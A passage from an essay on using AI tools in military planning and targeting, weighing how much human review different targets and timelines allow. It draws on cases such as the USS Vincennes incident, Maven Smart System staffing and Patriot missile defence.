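On these figures, striking at once saves more lives than checking first. The check is worthwhile only if the chance of a truck is above about 38%. For an ammunition store that will still be there tomorrow, waiting does almost no harm, so the check is worthwhile even if that chance is only 5%. The calculation counts all deaths equally, which neither the law nor the commander has to do, but it shows why using the same review time for every target would be a mistake.

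Human reviewers also make mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the Air Force's DASH trial, fewer than half of the crews' own plans were workable, so a slow staff working alone may do more harm than a program with a quick human check. A Small Wars Journal article calls for tighter control but acknowledges that AI could help commanders distinguish civilians from fighters and estimate collateral damage more precisely. A force can test whether a particular tool does this by comparing results on the same past cases with and without it.

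A force that spends ten minutes checking the position of an enemy gun may lose its own guns to an opponent that doesn't. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time from detecting a target to firing at it. Marijan replies that military advantage is not the same as better decisions, and that mistakes also spread faster when targeting speeds up. Competition is a weaker reason to hurry when the targets are a long list of fixed buildings, and hitting the wrong one also wastes a bomb and an aircraft that the force could have used elsewhere.

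Faster tools could also free people to check the machine's work more thoroughly. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of an American targeting cell in Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If that is roughly right, a force could assign a few hundred people as reviewers and still save most of the labour.

### Hours for a plan, seconds for a missile

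The brigade staff at the river had up to eight hours for planning. If a program drafts their courses of action in a minute, they have time to rerun it, ask another unit about the river, and have someone who hasn't seen the program's ranking look for flaws in the best plan. Most of the safeguards fit into those hours, provided the commander doesn't use the time saved to ask for many more plans.

The same goes for many planned strikes. Marijan describes an American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran in 2026 that killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Later reporting suggests that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was probably responsible. The school was a fixed site, so if that reporting is right, a fresh look at it might have prevented the strike.

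A crew facing a ballistic missile can't do this checking after the alarm sounds, so its commanders have to do most of it beforehand. They can test the software against friendly aircraft as well as missiles, put false tracks into drills, and close the gaps in codes and communications that the Patriot inquiries found. They also have to decide where and when the system may fire automatically, and who can switch that mode off.
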